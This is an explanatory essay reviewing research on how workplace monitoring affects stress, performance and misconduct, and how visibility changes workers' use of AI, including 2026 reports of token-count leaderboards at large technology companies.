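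The employee has to remember to press the pause button before opening a medical letter, and then finish within half an hour. The button doesn't protect a friend who messages her while recording is on.

Summarising activity instead of keeping the exact words is a better safeguard, because a leak can't expose words that nobody stored. But it suits Meta's purpose much better than that of the analyst's firm. Meta can train a model to use dropdown menus without recording who clicked or what the email said. To decide whether the analyst or the assistant wrote a paragraph, her employer needs a record of its exact words, when it appeared and whose computer it was on.

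## How does being monitored change work and workers?

A recording can change the analyst's work even if it never leaks and no manager opens it, because she knows she is being recorded. She might take fewer breaks and type faster. She might also avoid trying an odd comparison that would look foolish in a replay, or think on paper, where the software can't record her. Employers who buy monitoring tools hope for changes like fewer breaks and faster typing, and researchers have been testing since the 1980s whether they get them.

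### Why being watched might help or hurt

The usual argument for monitoring comes from agency theory, the branch of economics about hiring people to act on one's behalf. An employer can't specify every detail of a job, so an employee can do less than she is able to without risking her salary. Suppose an analyst could finish a report on Wednesday but hands it in on Friday. Her employer can't tell whether the report was difficult or she was slow, but an activity log would show two idle days. If she knows she is being logged, she will probably hand it in on Wednesday.

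Many psychologists think the effect depends on the task. An audience makes people more alert, which tends to help with tasks they have practised often and interfere with those they still have to work out. If so, the analyst would copy figures into a template faster under observation, but would find it harder to work out why sales fell in the north. *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (Kalischko and Riedl, 2021) reviews studies going back to 1987 and lists seven in which monitoring had a less favourable effect on performance when tasks were difficult.

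Critics of monitoring expect people to see it as a sign that their employer doesn't trust them, and to work less hard. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) summarise the experiments on this in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*. Falk and Kosfeld showed in 2006 that control can reduce effort in this way, but later researchers found that the loss doesn't always cancel out the gains from control. Monitoring can also leave people less freedom in how they work, and a demanding job is more stressful for someone who can't decide how to do it.

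All of these predictions could be true at once. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite a 2024 study by Herz and Zihlmann, in which monitoring reduced performance most among people who worked because the task interested them. Logging might therefore raise the output of a colleague who does as little as he can and lower that of an analyst who likes her job. The firm's total output could stay the same while more of it comes from the people who care least.

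### More stress, about the same output

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them. It covers 63 studies and 70 separate groups of people. The table gives the average correlation between monitoring and each of four outcomes, with the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of averages that fit the data. The last column shows what each correlation would mean in a firm that monitored half of its staff.

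| Outcome | Groups | Correlation (r) | 95% interval | Monitored half compared with the other half, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | -0.10 | -0.16 to -0.04 | 0.20 lower |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 0.22 higher |
| Performance | 32 | -0.01 | -0.06 to 0.03 | 0.02 lower |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as slacking on purpose or wasting the firm's resources | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.18 higher |

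The last column is 2r divided by the square root of 1 minus r squared. For stress, that is 0.22 divided by 0.994, or about 0.22. If a firm monitors half its workers and stress scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen monitored worker will be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference.

These effects are small, but Siegel and colleagues argue that they could still seriously harm people who are monitored at work for many years. That is possible, but people might also get used to monitoring, and few studies have followed workers long enough to find out.

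The result for performance should worry employers more. The interval is narrow, and even at its upper end, 0.03, the monitored half would do only 0.06 standard deviations better. Quantity and quality of work had the same average, -0.01. One possible reason is that people shift their effort towards whatever the employer measures. Siegel and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Stanton and Julian, who found that employees concentrated on the monitored parts of their work and neglected the rest. If the analyst's firm counted the pages she wrote each week, she would have reason to write more pages and check fewer figures.

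Counting studies makes monitoring look better for performance than averaging their results does. Kalischko and Riedl found nine studies in which monitoring improved performance, four in which it reduced it and seven with no effect. But a count gives a tiny study as much weight as a large one, and a gain of 1% as much weight as a loss of 20%. The count and the average both link monitoring to more stress. Thirteen studies found an increase, two found a decrease and five found no effect.

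The average correlation between monitoring and stress can hide large differences between workplaces. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation varies across studies with a standard deviation of 0.18. If the true values follow a bell curve around the average of 0.11, monitoring would be associated with less stress in about a quarter of settings.

Some of that variation comes from the difference between laboratories and real jobs. The average correlation with stress was zero in the 13 laboratory groups and 0.16 in the 21 workplace groups. Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably understate the effect, because nobody in a laboratory can lose a job or a bonus. This makes sense, but the workplace figure could also be too high. Almost all the workplace studies compared people who already had different amounts of monitoring. Employers monitor some jobs, such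 as call-centre work, more closely than others, and those jobs may be stressful for other reasons.

Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, combined 73 samples totalling 17,512 people and found a correlation of 0.19 between monitoring and stress. If a firm monitored half its workers, a correlation of that size would put their stress 0.39 standard deviations above that of the other half. The correlation was much the same whatever employers monitored and whatever reason they gave. The researchers adjusted their figures for the imprecision of questionnaires, but the unadjusted correlation was 0.17, so the adjustment explains little of the gap between their result and that of Siegel and colleagues.

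They also found a positive correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and task performance, which is how well people do the core of their jobs. For performance as a whole, including learning and extras such as helping colleagues, the correlation was 0.05 and the interval included zero.

The gain in task performance doesn't seem to have held up. According to Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, there is no consistent gain in the final version of *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (*Personnel Psychology*, 2023), in Siegel and colleagues' paper, or in a 2025 meta-analysis by König. All three show more stress.

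Even in the 2020 figures, only one kind of monitoring was linked to better performance. Monitoring the person, for example by video or location tracking, had a correlation of 0.19 with task performance. Monitoring the task, for example by measuring typing speed, had a correlation of 0.01, with an interval from -0.07 to 0.08. Stress rose in both cases. Keystroke logs and agent traces mostly record the task, so on this evidence an employer who introduces them should expect somewhat more stress and no extra output. Screen video is harder to classify because it records both the person and the task.

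### Which workers the studies cover

Most of the studies that Siegel and colleagues combined took place in call centres or laboratories, and many participants were students or clerical workers. In one experiment, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another they made as many paper planes as they could. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier. Both teams collected their studies before the release of ChatGPT, so their averages can't include anyone who worked as the analyst does, with an AI assistant that can write a whole report.

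Call-centre work also differs from hers in how easily it can be measured, which probably matters. A firm can easily count and time calls, so a monitoring system measures something close to what the firm wants. There is no similar count for deciding which comparison a client needs. Monitoring may therefore work better in call centres than in her office, and some call-centre evidence is positive. In *The Invisible Eye*, a longitudinal study found that agents' calls were better when less time passed between electronic assessments. Frequent assessment may have kept agents alert, or they may have benefited from the attention of supervisors who made the effort to assess them often.

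Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025) also report a benefit in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*. They surveyed 223 employees in China twice and found better job performance where employers monitored more, whether the monitoring was meant to develop people's skills or to prevent misconduct. Self-efficacy, people's confidence that they can do their work, accounted for part of the link. A survey like this can't rule out that good performers view monitoring more favourably, or that well-run firms both monitor more and perform better.

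Randomised experiments in real workplaces would settle such questions, but Siegel and colleagues found only three. In one of them, by Gosnell and colleagues (2020), airline captains used less fuel when monitored, especially when they had a target to meet, so monitoring can change the behaviour of highly skilled professionals. But fuel is easy to measure, and the airline wanted to save it.

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling describe a 2023 online experiment by Mugerman and colleagues that imitated remote work. A low level of control improved performance, and increasing it had no further effect. If this is also true of office work, recording every keystroke would give an employer little more output than a light check.

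### Working behind a curtain

The averages compare people who are monitored with people who are not, but show little about what people do differently. To study this for *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) got his research assistants hired at a factory in southern China. Its 14,000 workers made mobile phones and similar devices on open floors the length of several football fields. Managers could see every line, and they believed this helped them spot problems and copy good ideas.

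Three students who had grown up in China worked as ordinary operators at the factory for a month and lived in its dormitories. Only three senior managers knew who they were. During breaks, the students went to an office on another floor to dictate what they had seen, and their notes covered about 800 hours of observation. They found that operators worked hard to hide departures from the official procedure, including those that made the line run better. One worker explained that when something went wrong, operators needed to adjust the line to meet their target, but an outsider who saw them breaking the rules would blame the problem on the adjustment.

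Bernstein recounts older studies in which managers did the same. In the 1950s Melville Dalton described managers who had orders to carry out surprise inspections but phoned the departments beforehand to say when they would start and which route they would take.

Bernstein came back planning an experiment that would make some of the lines more visible. When engineers hung a curtain to separate two lines, an operator said it would be nice to have curtains all around the line because the workers could be much more productive. Bernstein decided to test her idea instead.

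He chose two of the factory's 16 lines at random. Each had a day crew and a night crew, so four crews worked behind curtains for five months and the other 28 carried on as before. The table shows the average number of fault-free devices per hour.

| Crews | Before the curtains | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind curtains (4) | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
| In the open (28) | 219.1 | 218.2 | -0.9 |

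The curtained crews' output rose by about 25 devices an hour, or 11.5%, relative to the other crews. Bernstein's other statistical models gave gains between 15 and 25. Only two lines had curtains, so luck could account for some of the difference, but the gain was still statistically significant in a stricter test that reduced each crew's record to one figure before the curtains and one after.

People sometimes work better just because researchers are paying attention to them, which is called the Hawthorne effect. Bernstein could check for this because the night crews believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing, so they had no reason to feel special. Their output rose too.

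According to the operators, three changes contributed about equally:

- They could fix small problems themselves. Before the curtains, one of the students had seen a blockage attract managers at once and then wait two hours for the right engineer to approve a solution.
- They could try out new ideas before having to explain them to a manager.
- They could avoid interruptions from outside without spending effort on hiding.

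Workers who had stayed at one station for months or years also taught themselves their neighbours' jobs, so they could move to wherever the line was slowest.

The 11.5% gain is not a reliable guide to what would happen if office workers were left alone, because the operators were doing repetitive work and had privacy as a group. Inside the curtain, they could see one another better than before because they no longer had to hide, whereas an analyst working alone at home has no team to share her privacy with.

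Still, the experiment is highly relevant to process telemetry, because the curtain hid only how the work was done. The factory's computers kept counting each line's output and faults, and engineers kept watching those figures. Keystroke logs and session recordings take away the kind of privacy that the curtain gave workers.

Hiding would also spoil the record as evidence of who did what. If the analyst fears a replay that shows three bad openings before a good one, she can draft on paper and type up the result. Her log will then look like transcription, although she did all the work herself. The more her employer relies on the log, the more reason she has to work where it doesn't record.

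Several workers in *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study based on interviews and Reddit posts, said the stress of continuous surveillance by such software made them less productive. Remote workers monitored by programs such as Hubstaff and ActivTrak also worried about privacy, since the software tracked their screens, mouse movements, keyboard activity and idle time. People who post about monitoring on Reddit are more likely than most to hate it, so these accounts don't show how common the problem is, but they match what the operators told Bernstein.

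### Breaking rules under surveillance

Employers also monitor people to prevent misconduct, but monitoring is associated with slightly more of it in Siegel and colleagues' averages. In two studies reported in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) found that monitored employees were substantially more likely to do things such as cheat on a test, steal equipment or deliberately work slowly.

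They think this happens because monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility for what they do. People usually follow their own moral standards when they see their conduct as their own decision, but if they feel that a system is in charge of it, they may, without noticing, let the system decide what is right and wrong. The analyst might stop asking whether it is honest to round up a figure, because nothing has flagged it.

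The effect was smaller among employees who felt that their employer treated them fairly, although Thiel and colleagues expect monitoring to always do some damage of this kind. The misconduct can be fairly mild, as Thiel told BRINK that his definition of deviance ranges from sabotage and theft to being late for work.

The other evidence on misconduct is weaker than it looks. Siegel and colleagues included an earlier paper by Thiel in their average, so the two results aren't fully independent. Only one of the 11 groups they averaged was in a laboratory. The rest came from workplaces, where misconduct could easily have led to the monitoring, since firms with a theft problem have good reason to install cameras.

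*A study on the positive and negative effects of different supervisor monitoring* (2024), a survey of remote workers, found a correlation of 0.46 between electronic monitoring and deviant behaviour. That is large for this kind of research and about five times the average in the meta-analysis. But the same doubt applies, because if managers monitor people they already distrust, a survey would find a correlation even if monitoring had no effect on anyone's behaviour. Monitoring also went with lower self-efficacy (-0.17), the opposite of what the Chinese study found, and had no relation to work engagement (0.006).

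Taken together, the evidence doesn't show that monitoring usually causes misconduct. But it gives employers little reason to believe that general monitoring prevents it.

### A manager or an algorithm

Software can also evaluate what it records, as keystroke detectors do when they score a text as composed or copied. People seem to react differently to evaluation by an algorithm than by a manager, though experiments have produced conflicting results about which is worse.

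Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, ran four experiments and found that participants generally felt they had less autonomy under algorithmic surveillance than under human surveillance. They also criticised algorithmic surveillance more. In the first experiment, 107 people recalled being monitored. In the next two, with 157 and 117 people, participants came up with ideas while a person or an algorithm monitored and evaluated them, and those monitored by the algorithm performed worse. In the last, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. Participants were more inclined to resist algorithmic surveillance in the first and last experiments.

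Dorner and Fellner-Röhling got a different result with a much simpler task. They put 488 people, nearly all of them students, into pairs of a manager and a worker. The worker had 90 seconds to drag up to 50 sliders on a screen to their exact midpoints, and both earned 12 points for each slider placed correctly. Before each round, the manager could impose a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the group. A worker who fell short of it earned nothing, but the manager still got paid. In half of the experiment, an algorithm made this decision for the manager at random, though the participants didn't know it was random.

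Workers did better when a human manager imposed a minimum, and a high minimum did no more harm than a low one. When the algorithm imposed the minimum, their performance didn't clearly change.

The gain from human control came with a loss of trust, which appeared in the last part of the experiment. Each worker received 100 points and could send some, all or none of them to the manager. The experimenters tripled the points sent, and the manager could return any amount or nothing. Workers whose manager had controlled them were less likely to send anything. An employer who looked only at the slider results would have judged the minimum a success and missed the loss of trust.

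The two sets of results may differ partly because the tasks did. Schlund and Zitek's participants had to think of ideas, while Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's had to move sliders, which fits the view that supervision does more harm on tasks that take thought. Schlund and Zitek's algorithm also evaluated people, but Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's only decided whether a minimum applied. If a program scores the analyst's writing, her situation is closer to that of Schlund and Zitek's participants, which suggests that the scores could make her reports worse. However, Schlund and Zitek compared surveillance by algorithms with surveillance by people, so their experiments don't show how she would have done with no surveillance.

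People may object to monitoring by algorithms partly because it leaves out their circumstances. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025), van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden argue that this loss of context strongly affects whether people comply with surveillance, find ways around it or resist it. They surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, who do paid tasks through websites, three times. An office worker could have the same complaint, since a manager can ask her why her computer was asleep, while a program may just count the time as idle.

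### Purpose, openness and control

Employers can choose what they record, what they tell people about it and how much say people have. Ravid and colleagues compared studies in which these features varied. They call monitoring more invasive when it covers more of what people do, reports on individuals instead of groups, or gives people less control over it. The table shows how each feature correlated with people's attitudes to their work and with their performance.

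| More of this feature | Attitudes | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Openness about the monitoring | 0.24 | 0.10 (interval includes zero) |
| Invasiveness | -0.17 | -0.22 |
| Workers' control over the monitoring | 0.24 | 0.06 (interval includes zero) |

The correlation of -0.22 between invasiveness and performance comes from only six samples, and its interval runs from -0.42 to -0.01, so the true figure could be close to zero. But there is no sign that more invasive monitoring improves people's work. An employer who records the analyst's screen continuously for better evidence of who wrote a report may get a worse report.

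Openness about monitoring has its clearest effect on how people feel, correlating at 0.38 with job satisfaction and 0.22 with a sense of fair treatment. Ravid and colleagues found only two studies on whether openness reduces stress, too few to analyse, but Kalischko and Riedl list five in which announcing the monitoring thoroughly reduced the stress it caused. Telling people costs an employer almost nothing, so it would be worth doing even if the evidence were much weaker.

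Evidence is mixed on whether telling workers the purpose of monitoring improves their performance. In Ravid and colleagues' 2020 analysis, monitoring correlated with better task performance when employers said it was for judging performance (0.08) or for safety and administration (0.20). When employers gave no reason, the correlation was -0.05, and its interval included zero. Siegel and colleagues found the opposite order, with 0.03 for monitoring without a stated reason and -0.04 for monitoring meant to maintain performance, but both intervals included zero and they drew no conclusion from the difference. Stating a purpose may help, but it is unlikely to raise output much.

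Purpose seems to have more influence on attitudes. Ravid and colleagues found that attitudes to work were worse when the purpose was to judge performance (-0.20). In Schlund and Zitek's call-centre experiment, telling people that an algorithm was monitoring them to help them develop, not to evaluate them, reduced both their loss of autonomy and their resistance. But an employer who records the analyst to divide the credit for her report, and sets her bonus accordingly, is evaluating her. Telling her that the recording was for her development would be untrue, and she would find that out when she received her bonus.

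Monitoring was more strongly linked to stress and lower job satisfaction when it included feedback to workers. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress when the system told workers how they were doing, and -0.02 when it did not. The correlation with job satisfaction was -0.31 with feedback and -0.10 without it. The researchers suggest that the feedback may not have been useful, since workers already know roughly how much they have done.

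A simpler explanation is that the groups were studied in different settings. In the stress comparison, all 11 groups without feedback were in laboratories, while three of the four groups with feedback were in real workplaces. The comparison is therefore mostly between laboratories and workplaces. It can't show whether the analyst would be better off seeing her own log, though she might well want to see it, if only to correct it.

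Where monitoring software runs can matter to workers as much as what it records. A marketing coordinator in Mexico, interviewed for *It's Always a Losing Game*, had an American employer that made her install tracking software on her own computer. She said she would feel differently about it if the company gave her a separate work computer.

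## How does being watched change the use of AI?

An employer who records how the analyst uses AI will probably change how much she uses it. If she thinks her manager looks down on people who rely on an assistant, she might use it less, or use it on her phone. If her firm celebrates heavy users, she might give the assistant jobs that nobody needs done. In both cases, the log could be accurate and still be a poor guide to how she would work if she weren't being recorded. Researchers have measured how much visibility discourages AI use. The evidence that it can also inflate AI use comes mostly from reporting on technology companies in 2026.

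### Worse answers for the sake of appearances

For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), David Almog of Northwestern University hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, to label 50 blurred pictures. For each picture, a worker chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, boat or clock, and then saw an AI's answer. If the two differed, the worker could keep the original choice or switch to the AI's. The instructions said, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time.

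The job paid $10. Almog told the workers that he would invite 30% of them back at double the pay, guided by scores from a human resources specialist, and assigned each worker at random to one of three groups. The groups differed only in what they knew about the specialist:

- **Private.** The specialist would see only the share of final answers that were correct.
- **Visible.** The specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.
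- **Visible with reassurance.** The specialist would see both figures, and knew that all the workers had passed a careful screening and had good records on Upwork.

All the workers knew the specialist would score them on how accurate they were likely to be if they repeated the job with the same AI. Following the AI usually improved accuracy, so they had little obvious reason to avoid it. The table compares the private group with the two visible groups combined.

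| Measure | Private | Visible |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 55.3% | 56.1% (no significant difference) |
| Pictures on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switches as a share of disagreements with the AI | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers that were correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The workers in the visible groups used AI less, and they apparently turned down good advice as readily as bad. To test whether they had become more selective, Almog cancelled 14% of the private group's switches at random. This cut that group's gain from using AI from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points that the visible groups gained. The visible groups also spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no better.

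Almog explains this with a simple model. A worker who only wants correct answers should switch to the AI's answer whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own. If she expects each switch to hurt her with the evaluator as much as losing a fifth of a correct answer would, she will switch only when she is less than 65% sure. If she is 75% sure, she will keep her own answer and give up ten percentage points of expected accuracy.

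Workers already kept their own answers too often when the AI disagreed, and being watched made them do it more. No worker was more accurate than the AI without its help. A worker who had switched to the AI's answer at every disagreement would have scored about 85%, well above the average for the group whose AI use was private.

The reassured workers switched answers on 25.9% of pictures, which was not significantly different from 26.5% in the other visible group. Almog had expected the reassurance to recover part of the loss, on the theory that people avoid AI when an evaluator knows little else about them. But many workers said in a questionnaire that it had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. An employer who tells the analyst that nobody doubts her ability may therefore not make her more relaxed about the log.

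### Workers mark one another down

Almog also tested whether workers misjudged how others would judge them. He asked 93 of those who returned from the visible groups to score 20 real profiles of other workers, each showing accuracy and reliance on AI. Part of their pay depended on how well one of the people they had scored did in the next job, and a higher score made a person more likely to be selected for this. They therefore had good reason to care only about accuracy.

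The evaluators penalised AI use anyway. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and an extra point of reliance on AI lowered it by 0.36. Adopting three more of the AI's answers therefore lowered the score slightly more than getting one picture wrong. In Almog's model, a worker facing that penalty should switch to the AI's answer only if she is less than 49% sure of her own, compared with 85% without the penalty. Of the 70 evaluators whose scores clearly depended on AI reliance, 69 gave lower scores for it.

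These evaluators had all done a job whose instructions said that a specialist would look at their reliance on AI, which may have suggested to them that relying on it was a bad sign. But being scrutinized in this way themselves had not made them more lenient.

The workers seemed to fear looking unsure of themselves. Each could choose one compliment for the public feedback on their Upwork profile. When the feedback would also show whether they had used more AI than average, the share who chose "confidence in your own judgment" rose from 11.9% to 25.8%. Almog had warned these workers that heavy reliance might worry future employers, so the question was somewhat leading. Stronger evidence is that about 30% of them asked him to leave the information about AI out of their feedback. He then left it out for everyone.

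*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports similar penalties in other settings, based on four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and they were right. AI users were judged more harshly than people who had help from a colleague or from other software, according to the Fuqua School of Business' podcast with the researchers, *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*

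Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code and varied only their description of how it was written. Engineers who believed that the author had used AI rated that person's competence 9% lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticise the use of AI much more for social tasks than for practical ones such as writing code or organising schedules. If so, the analyst risks more criticism for using an assistant to write an apology to a client than to write a script, and has more reason to hide it.

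The penalty may shrink as more managers use AI themselves. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, a 2024 poster by Reif and colleagues, describes a hiring task in which people who didn't use AI hired AI users less often. Almog's evaluators are a reason for doubt, however, since all of them had just done a job with an AI's help.

### Keeping AI out of sight

People who expect a penalty for using AI can use it less, as workers in Almog's study did, or hide their use. Most of the evidence on hiding comes from interviews, which are better for learning why people hide their use than how many do.

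Freelancers in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) mostly told clients about their AI use only if asked, and 7% said they wouldn't tell them at all. They knew that a client who objected might end the contract or want a refund. Many kept quiet anyway because they worried about falling behind and wanted to finish more jobs.

Bans on AI can lead people to hide their use of it. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked for companies that prohibited generative AI. Five of the eight used it secretly. Participants described taking care not to leave behind AI-generated material that could get them into trouble. One participant whose employer allowed some use kept descriptions of it vague for fear that the details would lead to restrictions. A log of approved tools at a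 company with a ban would show no AI use, so the company could easily conclude that the ban was working.

People hide some things more than others. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 short interviews about AI at work that Anthropic had published, 1,000 with people from the general workforce and the rest with scientists and creative professionals. It examined what AI can hide from colleagues and whether each worker resisted or allowed this.

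Workers were fairly protective of anything that touched on who they were. Many rewrote AI text to sound like themselves, or checked its references so that they could defend the work. They were much less troubled by using AI to hide their ignorance or how much effort they had made. Of those whose interviews touched on gaps in their knowledge, 93% used AI in ways that concealed the gaps and 2% avoided doing so. Of those whose interviews touched on how much work they had put in, 82% used AI in ways that concealed it and 6% avoided doing so.

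A language model did most of the sorting, though it agreed with two human coders on about 85% of the judgements they checked about which kinds of concealment came up in an interview. The category of people who let AI conceal something also includes those who never thought about who might notice. Still, the pattern suggests why people would resist process telemetry in particular. A replay of the analyst's session would show how little time she spent on a paragraph and, through her prompts, what she didn't know.

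### Writing for a machine

In Almog's experiment the judge was a person. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested what happens when the judge is an AI. In November 2024 they paid 208 Americans on the survey site Prolific to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of daily life. Captions had to be interesting, effortful and accurate, and each one that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph earned a dollar. Half the participants knew that a graduate student would judge their captions, and the other half knew that ChatGPT would. ChatGPT and three graduate students later graded all the captions.

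| Average per caption | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Time spent | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Share containing pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from the graduate students, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who wrote for an AI produced more text in less time. The graduate students graded their captions slightly higher, but that was because longer captions got better grades. An extra 100 characters was worth about one point from the students and half a point from ChatGPT. The captions written for an AI were 22 characters longer, so the students should have graded them about 0.22 points higher and ChatGPT about 0.11 higher. The students graded them only 0.10 higher, and ChatGPT graded them 0.27 lower. Both therefore gave captions written for an AI lower grades than other captions of the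 same length.

The finding on quality is less solid than the one on length. When Almog and colleagues looked separately at captions with and without pasted text, the students' grades no longer differed significantly between the two groups, but ChatGPT's grades still did.

The students gave pasted captions higher grades, so pasting doesn't explain the lower quality. But it suggests people were more willing to use outside help when no person would read their captions. They may have expected a human judge, but not ChatGPT, to disapprove of AI help. People judged by the AI also cared less about its opinion, and said they felt less happy about a high score than people judged by a person did.

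Pasted text doesn't always come from AI, so Almog and colleagues also asked participants whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT. Only 13 said yes. When the researchers offered a dollar for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag any of their captions as AI-written, 29 people said it would. Of the 26 participants who had pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions, half didn't expect to be flagged or wouldn't say that they did. An employer who relies on asking people about their AI use should expect many of them to leave it out.

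If an employer scored the analyst's reports with software, she might therefore write longer reports containing more of a chatbot's work. The employer's logs of her AI use would then partly reflect its own scoring system.

### When companies counted tokens

In early 2026 several large technology companies worried that their staff used AI too little. Some measured use by counting the tokens that their staff's AI tools processed. A token is about four characters of English, so a 3,000-character report is about 750 tokens. Agents use far more, because they repeatedly process files, instructions and their own earlier output.

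An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that it covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the 250 heaviest users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". In 30 days the company used over 60 trillion tokens, about 700 million per employee. The top user averaged 281 billion, which would be over 100,000 tokens a second, day and night. Munis estimates that this use could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

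The leaderboard came down two days after The Information, a technology news site, reported on it. Meta said the employee had removed it voluntarily. It was never an official measure, but staff had reasons to take it seriously, because Meta had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026 and kept a separate official dashboard of engineers' token use.

Engineers at Meta told Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, that many colleagues ran agents that used huge numbers of tokens and achieved little. Orosz's *The Pulse* reports that people at the top of the token leaderboard produced throwaway work, which was obvious to anyone who opened their prompt logs. The logs could therefore have exposed the inflated totals, but the ranking didn't require anyone to read them.

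At Microsoft, which had its own leaderboard, an engineer explained to Orosz how to inflate the count:

- Ask the AI questions that the documentation already answers, although this is ten times slower than looking them up.
- Have it build prototypes of features that nobody intends to finish.
- Use an agent for every task, including those that are faster by hand.

This engineer was fairly new and wanted to avoid looking like someone who used too little AI, not to win. That is the reverse of Almog's result.

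Salesforce set a minimum expected spend of $170 on two coding tools and let staff look up what their colleagues had spent. Orosz reports that many developers worked out the average and aimed slightly above it. They can't all stay above the average, since it rises as people spend more.

Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard called Kirorank, according to Roytburg (2026), *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. Amazon had told staff that token counts wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several said they thought managers were watching the counts anyway. Like the reassurance in Almog's experiment, Amazon's promise doesn't seem to have persuaded people to ignore the counts.

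Amazon dropped Kirorank in May and later said it had never been a formal or approved tool. In October it published a memo to its engineers, which Terkowitz (2026) introduces in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo calls token counts and similar measures "deeply flawed" but adds that they correlate well with the results that matter. According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), managers should find out why some people are near the bottom of their team's AI use and check that those near the top are delivering more. "Tokenmaxxing" is the industry's name for running up token counts.

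Amazon also tells engineers that if AI doesn't help with their work, "that is a finding, not a failing". This is sensible and might reduce the pressure on some people. But every team will have a bottom tenth however much AI it uses, and the people in that tenth know they will have to explain themselves. The memo doesn't say whether the measures count in formal reviews or promotions (Tilo, 2026, *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*).

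The correlation between tokens and results may be real. Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, says that his best engineer spends the equivalent of the engineer's own salary on tokens and is five to ten times more productive as a result. But the correlation is most reliable before people know that someone is counting their tokens. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

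There is a reasonable case for counting tokens anyway. Many developers distrust AI, and a leaderboard can push them to try it. It can also help a company find people whose methods are worth copying, as Conaway (2026) acknowledges in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* for DORA, a research programme on software teams. Conaway still thinks the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, and mentions reports of developers keeping their best prompts to themselves so that colleagues can't overtake them. Shopify seems to have had a better experience. It renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard", and its head of engineering asks the heaviest users what they are doing, so anyone using tokens just for show would have to explain it.

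These accounts come mostly from a handful of anonymous engineers. They show that some people inflated their numbers, and how, but nobody has published an estimate of what share of the tokens was wasted.

### What the log then measures

Almog's workers used AI less because they expected its use to count against them, while the engineers used it more because they expected it to count in their favour. Both groups adjusted their behaviour to suit whoever would see the record. When an employer measures the AI's share of the work, the result is therefore partly an effect of the measuring.

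In Almog's experiment, reliance on AI was 26.2% in the visible groups and 30.5% in the private group. An employer who took the visible groups' figure for workers' natural reliance would be about 14% too low, and would have to raise it by about 16% to match the private group's. The count contained no errors, so a better logger wouldn't have helped.

But 16% is not a suitable correction for office logs, because labelling pictures with an AI's recommendation is a very simple way to work with AI. The worker chooses between two answers, knows how often the AI is right, and has no prompts to write or drafts to edit. An analyst writing a report uses AI in dozens of small ways and usually can't tell how good any one suggestion is.

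She can also ask her questions on another device, and then the log will overstate the drop in her AI use. In the picture task, a worker who wanted to look independent had to turn down the recommendation and accept the worse result. Almog thinks his experiment probably understates the effect in ordinary jobs, where people are less sure what their evaluators want. That seems plausible, but employees who have worked for the same manager for years may worry less about a single number than freelancers competing for their next job.

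The caption experiment is closer to the analyst's work, but its texts were only a few sentences long, and it compared two kinds of judge instead of recorded and unrecorded work. The token stories come from coding but have no comparison group. No experiment here measures how much recording changes AI use in long pieces of writing or real software projects.

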